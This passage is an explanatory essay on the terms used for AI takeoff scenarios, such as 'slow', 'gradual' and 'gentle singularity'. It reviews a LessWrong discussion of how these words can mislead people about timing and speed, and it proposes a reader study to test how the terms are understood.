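Arnold's main complaint about "slow" concerned dates. The commenter who also objected to "soft", "smooth" and "gradual" worried that people would expect to have more time to react than they would. Another commenter attributed the early preference for Christiano's slow takeoff over FOOM to "status quo bias and respectability bias". On this view, a reassuring word can make a forecast of enormous change seem moderate and lead people to prepare too little.

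Arnold agreed that terms shouldn't mislead, but didn't want to "micromanage" everything they imply. One reason was that there is no clear line between choosing a word for clarity and choosing it to manipulate people. Others can't easily tell which you are doing, especially if they disagree with you about what the word implies. Arnold also worried about a "red queen race", in which each side keeps promoting terms that suit its agenda and all the effort leaves nobody ahead. (When Arnold did try to find a word with the right feel, the result was "rolling" as a replacement for "smooth". Arnold had no good partner for it, and somebody had already called it unintuitive.)

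The worry about a contest of slogans looks reasonable after 2025. Altman's "gentle singularity" and the Future of Life Institute's "reckless race to recursive self-improvement" both refer to AI that helps build better AI. "Gentle" is meant to reassure people and "reckless" to alarm them, but neither word specifies when takeoff would happen, how long it would last or what shape it would have.

But Arnold's reply doesn't fully answer the commenter. If people who hear "gradual" expect to have ten years to react when the speaker means one year, they are mistaken about a fact, just as people are when they take "slow" to mean "late". Correcting that mistake is a matter of clarity, even if it also makes people more worried. Arnold's warning applies better to a word chosen for the mood it creates, as "exponential" partly was.

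Another participant in the thread thought that people who say "slow" or "fast" takeoff often aren't really thinking, and suggested that they stop using the phrases and ask themselves why they wanted to discuss the subject. This avoids an argument over replacement terms, but it's more practical in a conversation than in a headline.

### A whole outlook in one word

A later reviewer of Arnold's post on LessWrong thought that such terms come to stand for a whole worldview. The reviewer thought this had already happened to "short timelines" and "long timelines", and that "fast" and "slow" takeoff might be next. The reviewer had understood slow takeoff as a reason for optimism, since people would have time to fix problems as AI gradually became more powerful. Someone who hears "I expect a slow takeoff" may therefore take it as an expression of hope as well as a forecast.

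The phrase "long timelines" has drifted from its ordinary meaning. One commenter on the post complained of hearing the AI researcher Yann LeCun say something like "I have long timelines" to mean that nothing crazy would happen in the next five years. The commenter wanted to reserve the phrase for more than fifty years, or for dates after 2100, because that is closer to what people outside the field would take it to mean.

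The reviewer also understood Arnold's title differently from Arnold, who meant a takeoff that arrives sooner. For the reviewer, "fast" describes the slope of the curve, so an "even faster takeoff" is a steeper one.

The reviewer hoped for terms that state the prediction more directly, and suggested "slow doubling before faster doubling". This is close to Christiano's test but leaves out the numbers the test depends on. If an economy takes 23 years to double and then doubles again in one year, a slow doubling has come before a faster one, yet Christiano would call the takeoff fast.

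The reviewer's other suggestion was to combine two pairs, rapid or gradual takeoff with soon or late onset. Altman had used a similar grid for OpenAI's plans, with short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, and said that many at the company considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. The reviewer's version has the advantage that "onset" clearly refers to the start:

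| | Gradual takeoff | Rapid takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Soon | starts in 2028, ends in 2038 | starts and ends in 2028 |
| Late | starts in 2036, ends in 2046 | starts and ends in 2036 |

In this example, superintelligence arrives two years earlier if takeoff starts late and is rapid than if it starts soon and is gradual. A listener who wants to know when superintelligence will arrive still has to ask how long a "gradual" takeoff lasts. The reviewer recognised that it is hard to describe a prediction when, as a LessWrong saying has it, "You Get About Five Words".

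### An untested prediction

Much of this argument depends on what people think when they hear the words, but neither Arnold nor anyone who replied cited a test with lay readers or officials. The evidence in the thread consists of personal recollections, including Arnold's of misunderstanding "slow takeoff" for years. These show that even people who follow the subject closely make the mistake, but not how common it is or whether "smooth" or "gradual" would cause less confusion.

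Research on expert surveys gives some indirect evidence that wording matters. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same AI milestone in different ways can shift researchers' estimates by 10 to 15 years. Those shifts come from how the question was asked, though, not from adjectives for takeoff.

Researchers could test these complaints directly by giving several groups the same short forecast, changing only whether it calls the takeoff "slow", "gradual", "smooth" or "exponential", and asking each reader when superintelligence will arrive and how long governments will have to respond. The first answer would test Arnold's complaint about "slow", and the second would test the commenter's complaint about "soft", "smooth" and "gradual".
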